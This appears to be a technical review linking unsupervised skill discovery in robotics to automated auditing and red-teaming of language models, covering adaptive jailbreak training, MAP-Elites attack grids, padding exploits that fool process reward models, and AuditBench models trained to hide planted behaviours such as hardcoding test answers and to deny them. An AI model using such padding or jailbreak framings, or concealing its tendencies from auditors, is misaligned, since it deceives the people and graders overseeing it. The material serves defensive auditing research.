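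On Ant and a simulated humanoid, LSD covered more ground than all the methods it was compared with, including versions with hand-picked coordinates. With 16 separate labels, it learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips on Ant. Adding the constraint to DIAYN without changing the rest of the reward did not produce large movements.

If the label vectors don't average to zero, the agent can collect reward by travelling far in one direction under every label, and all the skills collapse into one. LSD avoids this by giving each label's vector a 1 in its own position and −1/(N − 1) in the others, where N is the number of labels.

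### Choosing the distance

LSD treats all the numbers in a state alike, so a robot arm can cover as much distance by waving about as by pushing an object. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, replaced the straight-line distance with one based on how unlikely a change is under the current skills:

d(s, s′) = −log p(s′ | s) + constant

CSD treats rare changes as long distances. Once the robot learns to make a change reliably, that change counts for less, so the robot earns more reward for making harder ones.

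Park, Lee and colleagues tested CSD in a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle. No method was rewarded for completing these tasks. With 16 labels, CSD's skills completed 10 tasks on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and 0 for DADS. LSD's result shows that rewarding the wrong distance can be no better than ignoring distance. LSD had moved objects in many directions in its original paper, but those experiments applied its reward only to the object. In the CSD experiments, which removed that restriction, LSD mostly moved the arm.

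An auditor that used this distance would favour rare changes in the target's behaviour, which may include rare failures. Random replies are also unlikely, so the auditor could again end up pursuing noise. The inner product with z gives some protection, because a change earns a consistent reward only if the auditor can steer it in the direction z specifies.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance in time. The temporal distance between two states is the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. This works for camera images, where a difference in pixels may mean little. METRA replaces mutual information with

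I_W(S; Z) = W(p(s, z), p(s)p(z))

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one probability distribution into another. The distributions here are the actual pairing of states with labels and a random pairing. Mutual information stops rising once the skills no longer overlap, but this measure keeps rising as they move further apart.

The policy still receives a reward at each step of

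(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

for any two states one step apart. Distance in φ can therefore never exceed the number of steps between two states.

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robot tasks. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving for a four-legged robot and a humanoid when using camera images. Methods that rewarded exploration alone mostly produced chaotic movement. They failed to cover the floor even in the Ant task, because they could keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

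*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) argues that METRA's distance reward favours skills that move as fast as possible, and Park, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CSD, which also rewards distance, may miss slow ones. An auditor with a similar reward might push every conversation to an extreme and overlook failures that occur in ordinary use.

### Adding an exploration bonus

Other researchers keep the mutual-information reward and add a bonus for exploring. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, compared three such bonuses:

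- SMM adds Hazan and colleagues' reward for rarely visited states, −log d(s).
- APS adds the nearest-neighbour reward that other state-entropy methods use.
- DISDAIN trains several discriminators and rewards their disagreement, which tends to be high in unfamiliar states.

Another method uses one skill as a guide for the others. To choose the guide, it takes random walks from the end of each skill and selects the skill whose walks reach the least crowded area. If the discriminator can't yet recognise a skill, the method penalises that skill for acting differently from the guide. Skills spread out once the discriminator can recognise them.

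The table gives the percentage of each maze that the skills reached. The agent is a moving point in the first two mazes and Ant in the last two.

| Method | Empty maze | Maze with bottlenecks | Ant, empty maze | Ant, Π-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, no bonus | 100.0 | 52.4 | 72.7 | 22.5 |
| SMM | 100.0 | 54.8 | 99.5 | 25.4 |
| APS | 97.9 | 61.9 | 83.1 | 26.3 |
| DISDAIN | 100.0 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 22.9 |
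| Guide skill | 100.0 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 39.0 |

The bonuses added at most 10 percentage points in the maze with bottlenecks and 4 in the Π-shaped one. Kim, Lee and colleagues explain that SMM and APS push a skill away from familiar states without indicating where to go. The first skills to reach an area can use up DISDAIN's bonus before the rest arrive. The guide skill helped more, but Ant still missed most of the Π-shaped maze. Every method's discriminator received only the robot's position in the Ant mazes, so these results already include the benefit of hand-picked coordinates.

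*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) instead rewards each skill when its density of visited states differs from that of the other skills, and adds a separate incentive to explore.

### Is mutual information to blame?

Park, Rybkin and Levine attribute static skills to mutual information itself, because it does not measure distance. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute this explanation. They argue that METRA's success comes from mutual information plus an extra incentive to explore, and that the Wasserstein distance is unnecessary.

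Their argument begins with a standard lower bound on the mutual information between labels and steps. Writing Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), it is

E[Δᵀz] − E[log E_z′ exp(Δᵀz′)]

where z is the label that produced the step and z′ is a label drawn at random. The bound is high when a step matches its own label and doesn't match the others. Zheng and colleagues prove that METRA trains φ on an approximation of this bound. METRA's policy, however, receives only Δᵀz. The missing part grows with the length of Δ, so it discourages large movements, and leaving it out encourages exploration. LSD had dropped a similar penalty two years earlier.

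They also found that METRA's practical algorithm limits only the average squared length of a step, rather than enforcing its distance constraint for every pair of neighbouring states. After training on Ant, that average was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, but some individual steps exceeded the limit.

Zheng and colleagues then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ on the full bound and rewards the policy with Δᵀz alone. A second network learns successor features, which predict the total future change in φ, so the agent can estimate the value of an action for any label. CSF explored about as widely as METRA on four of six tasks, more widely on one that involved moving objects, and less widely on one with a four-legged robot.

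This is good evidence that METRA doesn't need the Wasserstein theory to work, but the original objective still isn't enough. When Zheng and colleagues put the missing term back into CSF's reward, so that the policy maximised the mutual-information bound alone, it failed to discover skills. Both sides therefore find that an agent needs an incentive beyond being recognisable. CSF also depends on the inner product, since performance collapsed when they replaced it with other ways of comparing steps and labels.

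METRA and CSF learn skills before they have a task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, which learns skills while pursuing a task, so that its choices in the task shape the skills. In an auditor built this way, the failure signal would shape the strategies from the start, but the auditor would also miss failures that the signal doesn't detect.

### Supplying examples of meaningful difference

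None of these distances helps much when almost every possible behaviour is meaningless. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained METRA on a humanoid with 69 controllable joint movements, and its arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random. Their own method, RGSD, starts with 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running and punching.

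RGSD first trains an encoder to give states from the same recording similar directions and states from different recordings different directions. It then trains the policy with DIAYN's reward, which in this setting is

κ · μ(s)ᵀz + constant

where μ(s) is the encoder's direction for the current state and κ is a fixed number. When z is the direction of a recorded motion, the reward teaches the robot to imitate it. Other values of z encourage new behaviour, and the robot practises both at once.

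The recordings contained only one sidestep, to the right. RGSD learned to sidestep in several directions while keeping the style, and it extended a punch at one target to punches at many. In a test where the robot had to walk backwards to a goal, it took a long detour if the goal was in front of it. Three imitation-based methods often abandoned the required style.

Rho, Trinh and colleagues also tried combining the recordings with METRA, but had trouble with repetitive motion. After a full stride, a walking robot returns to nearly the same pose. If the state describes only the pose, φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) is close to zero and walking gets almost no reward. Adding a clock or the robot's position to the state didn't solve this, because φ then mostly represented the added numbers.

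An auditor could use as reference examples failures whose causes it has already separated by repairing the target. The encoder would then learn to group failures by the repair that fixes them rather than by topic. RGSD has been tested only on body movements, and its new skills were variations on the recorded ones, so a text version might find new examples of known causes more readily than new causes.

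### A distance between causes

Rho and colleagues' language-guided method from 2024 is the closest precedent for measuring distance in text. A language model describes each state of a simulated robot, an embedding model converts the descriptions to vectors, and the distance is

d(s, s′) = 1 − cosine similarity of the two descriptions

The instructions to the language model determine which differences count. In one task, the model at first described only the distance between the robot's arm and an object, so the arm moved towards the object. After contact, the model described only how far the object had moved, so the robot pushed it. In another task with four objects, the robot learned to handle only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. The method found more varied skills than five earlier methods.

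An auditor could ask a model to describe why the target failed and to ignore the topic, but a description based on the transcript is only a guess about the cause. If the model described two cases of sycophancy as "bad medical advice" and "bad legal advice", they would still be measured as far apart even though both failures have the same cause.

Rewarding distance between ordinary embeddings could make matters worse. Song and colleagues found that embeddings of prompts mostly follow the topic. Suppose agreement with a false medical claim is 0.8 away from agreement with a false legal claim, but only 0.2 away from flattery about a medical essay. Mutual information gives the auditor no preference between these pairs if it can recognise both. An auditor that maximises distance would choose the medical and legal claims, even though they probably share a cause and the medical claim and the flattery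 probably don't.

Temporal distance, which seems to avoid embeddings, fails if the state is the whole transcript. φ can identify the label from the opening word, which stays in the transcript, and move one unit in the direction of z with every message, whatever the conversation contains. This satisfies METRA's constraint and earns the largest possible reward for labels of length 1. CSF has the same loophole. To close it, the state has to leave out the auditor's wording and the length of the conversation, and record something like how the target would now answer a fixed set of test questions.

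*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds the symmetries of a robot's surroundings into its skills. An auditor could similarly treat all paraphrases of a prompt as one state. That would remove differences in wording, but prompts on different topics would still count as different states.

To measure the distance between the causes of failures, an auditor would have to use the effects of repairs. For each failure, the auditor could list the share of it that each repair removes, then measure the ordinary distance between the lists. The table does this for three failures of the invented office assistant. The repairs targeted long documents (A), agreement with false claims (B) and excessive praise (C).

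| Failure | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates a dose at the end of a long leaflet | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Omits a nut warning at the end of a long recipe | 1.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Confirms a wrong dose that the user suggests | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The leaflet and the recipe are only 0.10 apart, while the two failures about doses are 1.33 apart. This is the ordering an auditor wants, but with 20 runs per condition, each failure takes 80 runs to measure. The auditor could measure a sample and train a faster model to predict the rest. None of these skill-discovery papers tests such a distance, and the distance can't distinguish between failures that no repair changes. Those failures would have zeros in every column and look identical even if their causes were different, so the auditor would have to investigate them separately.

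### Checking for static skills

An auditor can test a finished set of skills by removing one kind of difference between them at a time and checking whether a discriminator can still predict the skill labels. The discriminator needs retraining after each change, because the original may rely only on the opening word. It should be scored on held-out transcripts.

- **Strip the formatting.** Remove greetings, opening words, headings and punctuation habits from the prompts and the replies.
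- **Paraphrase.** Have another model rewrite every message in the same plain style.
- **Use failure labels only.** Replace each transcript with the category of failure that it contains, or "none".

The table shows the ideal results, in bits, for four sets of eight skills. The first three sets all elicit the same kind of failure.

| What differs between the skills | Whole transcript | Formatting stripped | Paraphrased | Failure labels only |
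|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing style | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kind of misconduct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Real skills will often fall in between. If four of the eight labels always elicit sycophancy and the other four always elicit invented sources, the score on failure labels is 1 bit, because there are only two recognisable kinds of failure.

The auditor should also send the paraphrased prompts to the target. If the failure disappears, the original wording may have been the trigger, as with the models that misbehaved when asked to format their replies as a Python string. The auditor should keep these cases even though the skill looks trivial.

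Failure labels describe outputs, not causes, so the auditor still needs to run the repair test before discarding skills that share a label or counting skills with different labels as separate findings.

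## Checking that the search is broad, and what coverage proves

An auditor's success rate can rise because it has found more kinds of failure or because it keeps producing the same kind, so breadth needs a separate measurement. The checks for static skills apply to a finished set of skills. Measuring breadth during training as well lets the person running the audit change the reward before the budget runs out.

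### Watching for narrowing

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the auditor, to write prompts that make a smaller target model, Phi-4-mini, comply with harmful requests. Tava rewarded the auditor only for success, and also trained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked. After each of its 24 updates, the auditor wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on.

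Attack diversity retention compares the spread of these attacks with their spread before training:

retention = Σ d_b(now) / Σ d_b(start)

where d_b is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the attacks for request b. A value of 1 means that the auditor has kept all its initial spread. In one run the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60. The measure only compares attacks written for the same request, so differences in topic should have little effect on it.

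| Run | After 8 updates | After 16 | After 24 | After 24, matched for length | Success on first attempt, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0%, 77% |

All three auditors became much more successful while losing more than a third of their spread. In the first two runs, retention initially rose, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, so an early check would have suggested that training was broadening the search. In the first run, retention later recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. A trend over several checks is therefore more reliable than any single value.

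Some of the decline comes from the attacks getting longer. By the end, attacks were on average 16% to 107% longer, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. Comparing only pairs of similar length raised the final figures to about 0.7. The correction is incomplete, because in two runs nearly all the late pairs fell into the longest length group, which has no upper limit. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing retention fall, which may make the decline look more certain than it is.

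An auditor that tracks only retention can't tell how many strategies are left. Tava assigned each successful attack to the most similar of seven described strategies. Averaged over the runs, the share of successes that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% early in training to 63% at the end. The first run finished with 79% of its successes in that category, while the third spread most of its successes over four categories. Their retention at that point was almost the same (0.64 and 0.62). The labels came from the same embedding model as the distances, and nobody checked them by hand.

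### Where the narrowing begins

In a companion study, Tava compared three versions of this training. The first repeated the original procedure, the second froze the target, and the third halved the auditor's learning rate.

| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Frozen target | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |

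Freezing the target, as most audits do, did not prevent the narrowing and may have made it start sooner. The timing is uncertain because Tava ran each version only once, and retention in the first two versions differed by 0.16 at the second update even though their settings had been identical until then.

From the first round, the successful attacks were more alike than the whole set of attacks, with the average distance between them 70% to 93% as large. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. Tava concludes that the narrowing seems to arise between the judge's verdict and the next version of the auditor, where training may reinforce the attacks that have just succeeded. The study didn't measure whether an update made particular attacks more probable, or try a different reward, so this explanation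 is untested.

The choice of monitor also affects whether a narrowing search is detected. By the end of the original procedure, between 83% and 88% of the auditor's training attacks began with the same four words. A measure of shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value because the rest of each attack still varied in wording. Embedding distance did detect the narrowing, but *PIPETTE* found that auditors can satisfy both kinds of diversity term, word-sequence and embedding, by rewording a few strategies.

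### Declaring the categories in advance

Instead of hoping that a measure of distance will pick out the right differences, a person can decide which differences matter. Quality-diversity search keeps the best example found in each of many declared categories. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

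1. Choose a few features and divide each into ranges, which together make a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random candidates, score them, and keep the best one in each cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its candidate.
4. Score the copy and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

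In an audit, the candidates are prompts and the failure signal supplies the score. Suppose the grid has strategy on one axis and language on the other. A French role-play prompt that scores 0.6 replaces one in the same cell that scores 0.4. A Polish prompt that makes a false claim scores only 0.3, but it is added if its cell is empty. A very effective attack can't displace prompts in other cells, because each prompt's score is compared only with scores in its own cell.

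The same rule can discard a useful finding. If two French role-play prompts expose different flaws, MAP-Elites keeps only the higher-scoring one. An auditor can avoid this by saving every failure separately and using the grid only to guide the search.

Mouret and Clune give two reasons why a cell may stay empty. It may be impossible to fill, like a cell for one-word prompts that contain a detailed backstory, or the search may have failed to find a candidate that fits. The grid looks the same in both cases.

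### Comparison with learned skills

A declared cell comes with a description, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out what a learned skill does. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with an attack strategy and a way of encoding the text, so that people defending a model can sort the results. However, using declared cells makes the search space smaller.

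The grid misses any difference that its axes leave out. For example, a grid of strategies and languages has no separate cell for a failure that appears only in the twentieth message of a conversation. Skill discovery could treat that failure as a separate behaviour without anybody naming it, provided the recorded state includes how the target's replies change over the conversation. It could just as easily use its labels for trivial differences.

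*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) compared four quality-diversity algorithms with four versions of DIAYN and DADS on simulated robots and mazes. All eight also received a reward for the task. The quality-diversity algorithms did as well as the others, sometimes better, and depended less on careful tuning, but no method did best everywhere.

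That result is weak evidence about language models. The researchers scored diversity by how well each method filled a grid, and for most of the tasks the robot's final position was the obvious choice of coordinates. A conversation has no equally obvious coordinates. The researchers also note that quality-diversity methods can need a hundred times as many interactions with the environment as reinforcement learning. Simulated steps cost little, but an auditor may have to pay for every query to the target.

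Some quality-diversity methods don't need a declared grid. AURORA, one of the algorithms that Chalumeau and colleagues tested, learns its axes by training a network to compress and reconstruct the recorded behaviour. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the compatibility of their text. Neither method provides the ready-made descriptions that come with a declared grid.

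### A grid of 625 cells

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses MAP-Elites to map where language models fail. One axis of the grid is how indirectly a prompt makes its request, from a plain question to a metaphor. The other is how much authority the user claims, from none to that of an administrator. Each axis is divided into 25 ranges. A language model places each prompt on the grid, and two judge models score the target's reply for ten kinds of harm. The reply's overall score is the highest of the ten, and a score above 0.5 counts as a failure.

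Each search started from 100 prompts and had a budget of 15,000 queries. The table compares MAP-Elites with random prompts and with two earlier attack methods, PAIR and TAP, in which one model keeps rewriting its prompts to get a worse reply from another. Coverage is the share of the 625 cells in which a search placed at least one prompt.

| Search | Llama-3-8B: coverage, cells with failures | GPT-OSS-20B: coverage, cells with failures | GPT-5-Mini: coverage, cells with failures |
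|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5%, 30 | 1%, 3 | 9%, 0 |
| TAP | 42%, 255 | 26%, 68 | 30%, 0 |
| PAIR | 61%, 291 | 63%, 73 | 59%, 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63%, 370 | 36%, 146 | 72%, 0 |

Coverage can be a misleading measure of success. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR reached 395 cells and found failures in 73, while MAP-Elites reached only 227 but found failures in 146. A search can also reach the right area and miss the failures there because its failure signal is too narrow. When the researchers replaced their harm score with a toxicity classifier in a separate test on Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites still covered 62% of the grid, but the number of cells with failures dropped from 370 to 288.

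GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage and no failures. This is good evidence that it is robust to single messages that vary in these two ways, but it doesn't tell us about long conversations or failures unrelated to the ten kinds of harm. The highest score on GPT-5-Mini was exactly 0.50 in every search. The settings seem to weight the judges' votes and their confidence equally, so 0.50 may be the most a reply can score when neither judge votes "unsafe".

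Coverage from a single run can also depend heavily on chance. Munshi and colleagues ran smaller searches on five other models, three times each. For Mistral Large 3, coverage averaged 27.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar average of 23.5%, but a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

They then placed a filter in front of Llama-3-8B that rewrote each prompt according to a set of principles. Only 27% of the cells that had contained failures still did, but coverage had also dropped from 63% to 19%. Nearly all the failures that disappeared were in cells that no longer had a result, so nobody knows whether the filter fixed them. Of the cells that still had a result, more than 91% contained failures.

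### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) distinguishes between different meanings of coverage. It tests a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution. Developers use these scores to choose between solutions and to train other models. An exploit is an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its score, and the exploit's severity is the size of that increase.

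The grid has 25 cells, for five kinds of edit in five sizes. The edits include adding a confident but unjustified conclusion, changing the final number, and padding the solution with extra "verification" steps. Shihab and Afrin define three kinds of coverage:

- **Visited coverage** is the share of cells in which the search scored at least one candidate.
- **Exploited coverage** is the share in which it found an exploit.
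- **Repaired coverage** is the share with a proven upper limit on the severity of any exploit that remains after a repair.

Repaired coverage is by far the hardest kind to establish. If an auditor attacks a repaired cell 45 more times and finds no exploit, one may still exist, because the cell may contain a huge number of possible edits.

Exploited coverage can also mislead, because a model with more exploited cells can have much milder exploits. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found exploits in ten of the 25 cells, and the worst raised a score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a reward model from the RLHFlow project, it found exploits in all 25 cells, but none raised a score by more than 0.005.

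### Why a percentage can't limit the worst case

Shihab and Afrin prove that no rule can predict the reduction in the worst remaining failure from the share of cells repaired. For example, repairing 96% of the cells does not have to reduce the worst remaining failure by about 96%.

Suppose a grid has 100 cells, each with a severity of 1. An auditor repairs 99 of them perfectly, and the repairs do no harm elsewhere. The last cell still has a severity of 1, so the worst case is as bad as before. The same is true for any number of cells and any coverage below 100%. Choosing the cells at random wouldn't help, because every cell in this example is equally severe.

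Repaired coverage does limit the average. Let ρ be the repaired share, ε the limit on severity in the repaired cells, and U a limit on severity in the others, including any harm that the repair causes there. Then

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε. The limit on the worst cell is the larger of ε and U, and the coverage figure provides no information about U.

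To illustrate this, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the highest was 1. They ran MAP-Elites on the grid and set the severity of every cell it reached to 0.017.

| Cells scored during the search | Coverage | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
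| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. At 96%, about 23 cells remained uncovered, and one of them had a severity of 0.62, compared with the roughly 0.04 predicted by the tempting rule. The average severity was then no more than about 0.04, so the repair would have seemed nearly complete to someone who looked only at averages.

The proof is enough to establish the result, and the artificial grid only illustrates it. The grid provides no evidence about repairing real models, because the researchers lowered the severities directly.

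### What would limit it

To limit the worst case, an auditor has to know how far any untested attack could be from a tested one. Shihab and Afrin prove that

worst severity ≤ ε + L · r

where ε is now the highest severity among the tested attacks after the repair. The covering radius r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. L is the fastest that severity can change with distance. If ε is 0.02, L is 2 and r is 0.1, no attack can have a severity above 0.22.

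They put measurements from the Qwen reward model into the formula, counting any two different kinds of edit as at least 1 apart. The limit was 0.48 whether they tested 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells, because at least one kind of edit was still missing. Testing all 25 reduced it to 0.02.

Shihab and Afrin stress that these figures are not guarantees. Their value of L, 0.46, is the steepest change they observed, and a steeper one may exist. They also measured distances between cells, although two edits in the same cell can be very different texts.

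The condition seems especially hard to meet for the failures that worry auditors most. Suppose a backdoor responds to one word, and adding that word moves a prompt only 0.01 while raising the severity from 0 to 1. L is then at least 100. Even if all the tested prompts were harmless, the auditor would need a tested prompt within 0.001 of every possible prompt to keep the limit at 0.1.

### How padding fools an average

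Most of the exploits that Shihab and Afrin found depend on how a process reward model's step scores are combined into a single score. For example, a correct solution might have four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.80. If an attacker changes the final answer to a wrong one, the last step's score falls to 0.5 and the average falls to 0.75, as it should. But if the attacker then adds six lines such as "Checking the result, the total is consistent", each scoring 0.95, the average of all ten steps rises to 0.87, and the wrong solution scores higher than the correct one.

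In general, adding m steps with an average score of u to a solution of k steps with an average of a changes the average by

m / (k + m) · (u − a)

In the example this is 6/10 × 0.20 = 0.12. If the model's overall score were the lowest step score instead, it would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, and padding could not have raised it again.

The researchers attacked 107 correct solutions to school maths problems, with 45 edits to each. They found 44 exploits with averaging and 1 with the lowest-step rule. An attacker can still beat the lowest-step rule by rewriting the lowest-scoring step, and the rule also fails if the model gives high scores to every step of a wrong solution.

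A control experiment supports padding as the cause. Every edit changed the final number in the same way. Some also added filler or restated the goal, while others corrupted an intermediate number, dropped a step or swapped two numbers in a calculation. All 47 exploits came from the edits that added text. The padding didn't have to sound persuasive, which ruled out the researchers' earlier idea that the attack needed deceptive reasoning.

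Changing the rule helped less clearly elsewhere. On harder problems from the MATH-500 set, it reduced the number of exploits only from 41 to 19, although the largest rise in score fell from 0.232 to 0.020. On the RLHFlow model, the number of exploits rose from 645 to 675, but those exploits were so small that a modest threshold would remove most or all of them.

### Repairing the reward model

Shihab and Afrin also fine-tuned the Qwen model to give lower scores to the exploits they had found. In their first test, a new search with averaging found 1 exploit, compared with 44 in the original search, the same figures as for the change of scoring rule. The two searches covered different sets of problems, so their results are only loosely comparable.

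A stricter test used 53 problems for the repair and 54 others for evaluation, with the same attack method before and after. Exploits affected 8 of the 54 evaluation problems before the repair and between 2 and 4 after it, depending on the random seed. The largest score increase from an exploit fell from 0.333 to between 0.18 and 0.21. The theorems allow this result, in which exploits become much rarer but the worst one remains more than half as severe as before.

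The diversity of the archive of exploits that MAP-Elites built did not explain the improvement, because training on randomly chosen exploits, on the results of an exhaustive search or on only the strongest exploits worked at least as well. MAP-Elites also covered fewer cells than random or exhaustive search. With 45 attempts per problem and 25 cells, it found exploits in 10 cells, while random and exhaustive search each found them in 12 and a search for only the highest severity found them in 3. An auditor can try every cell in a grid this small.

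In the stricter test, every exploit used for the repair came from the padding family, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would stop other kinds of edit. The repaired model got better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores became less accurate as estimates of whether a solution was correct.

### How many mechanisms lie behind the filled cells?

Changing the scoring rule is the kind of repair the intervention test requires. It removed 43 of the 44 exploits on the school problems, even though the exploits filled ten cells. Each kind of edit has only five cells, so the ten must include at least two kinds. But several of the other edits also add text, and any added text that scores well can raise an average. One mechanism could therefore explain nearly all the exploits in those ten cells.

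On MATH-500, the same change removed only 54% of the exploits, which suggests that they had another cause as well. The remaining exploits were small, so this second cause may not matter much in practice. Neither conclusion follows from the number of filled cells.

*Manifold of Failure* has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Munshi and colleagues describe the 370 cells where Llama-3-8B failed as "distinct vulnerability niches", but also say that the model's entire map forms a single region of failure. Llama-3-8B might fail in all 370 for one reason, such as weak safety training, or for several. Prompts in neighbouring cells differ only slightly in indirectness or claimed authority, so a separate cause for each cell would be surprising.

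Earlier work on robots suggests that the solutions in different cells often have a lot in common. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) measured how similar the stored solutions were as MAP-Elites ran. The solutions became more alike as the search improved them, both in a task where a 12-jointed arm had to reach thousands of different points and on a standard mathematical test function. For a six-legged walking robot, however, the solutions seemed to form several separate clusters.

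These clusters only suggest where to begin the intervention test. Rerunning the stored prompts on Llama-3-8B, with 20 runs for each of the 370 cells, would take 7,400 queries per repair, about half the budget of the original search. Testing 40 cells spread across the grid would take 800 queries, but could miss a cause confined to a few cells.

### Limiting the chance of a new kind of failure

Random testing can support a different guarantee, about how often new kinds of failure will occur. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a species they haven't recorded. The Good–Turing estimate, from 1953, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. If 2,000 test sessions included four kinds of failure that appeared only once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be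 0.2%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Its algorithm calculates an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure, and the limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary confidence limit wouldn't, because a developer who kept checking could stop when the limit happened to be low. In tests on records of real coding sessions, the new limit was even tighter than a Good–Turing limit designed for a single check.

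The developer can choose what counts as unseen. For example, a failure could count as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't address it. This is close to counting failure mechanisms, without requiring anyone to list them in advance. But the developer has to judge correctly whether an existing fix would work, which may mean applying it and retesting.

The basic guarantee applies to sessions drawn at random from the tasks the system will face in use. Li and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from a different mix of tasks and to imperfect automatic judges. An auditor that seeks out unusual prompts can't apply the basic guarantee directly to its results, because its prompts don't represent ordinary use. It could use random sessions to estimate how often new failures occur, and use the rest of its budget to look for rare ones.

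However, the limit doesn't depend on how severe the failures are, so a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million sessions would hardly affect it.

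## Testing the methods in an alignment audit

An alignment audit is a search for tendencies that a model's developer did not intend. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) treats audits before release as one part of overseeing AI, alongside monitoring models in use and investigating incidents.

Most of the searches described so far looked for a failure defined in advance, such as a toxic reply. An alignment audit looks for faults that the model may deny when asked, show only rarely, or show only after several messages. Auditors also don't have a complete list of the model's faults, so they can't calculate what share of them they have found. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves.

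### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is writing code that passes the tests for an impossible problem by hardcoding the expected answers.

The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant. For half the models, they used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 documents describing invented evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. They trained one version on replies with the confession edited out, and the other with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions. Combining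 fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Each configuration had 16 runs on every target.

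| Extra tool | What it adds | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Petri | Records of 50 simulated conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | The target continues raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
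| Prefilling with generated prompts | The auditor chooses how the target's reply begins | 51.6% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote a diverse set of prompts, ran them all on the target and gave the auditor the results. When the auditor wrote its own prompts for the same three tools, it succeeded in only about 35% of runs.

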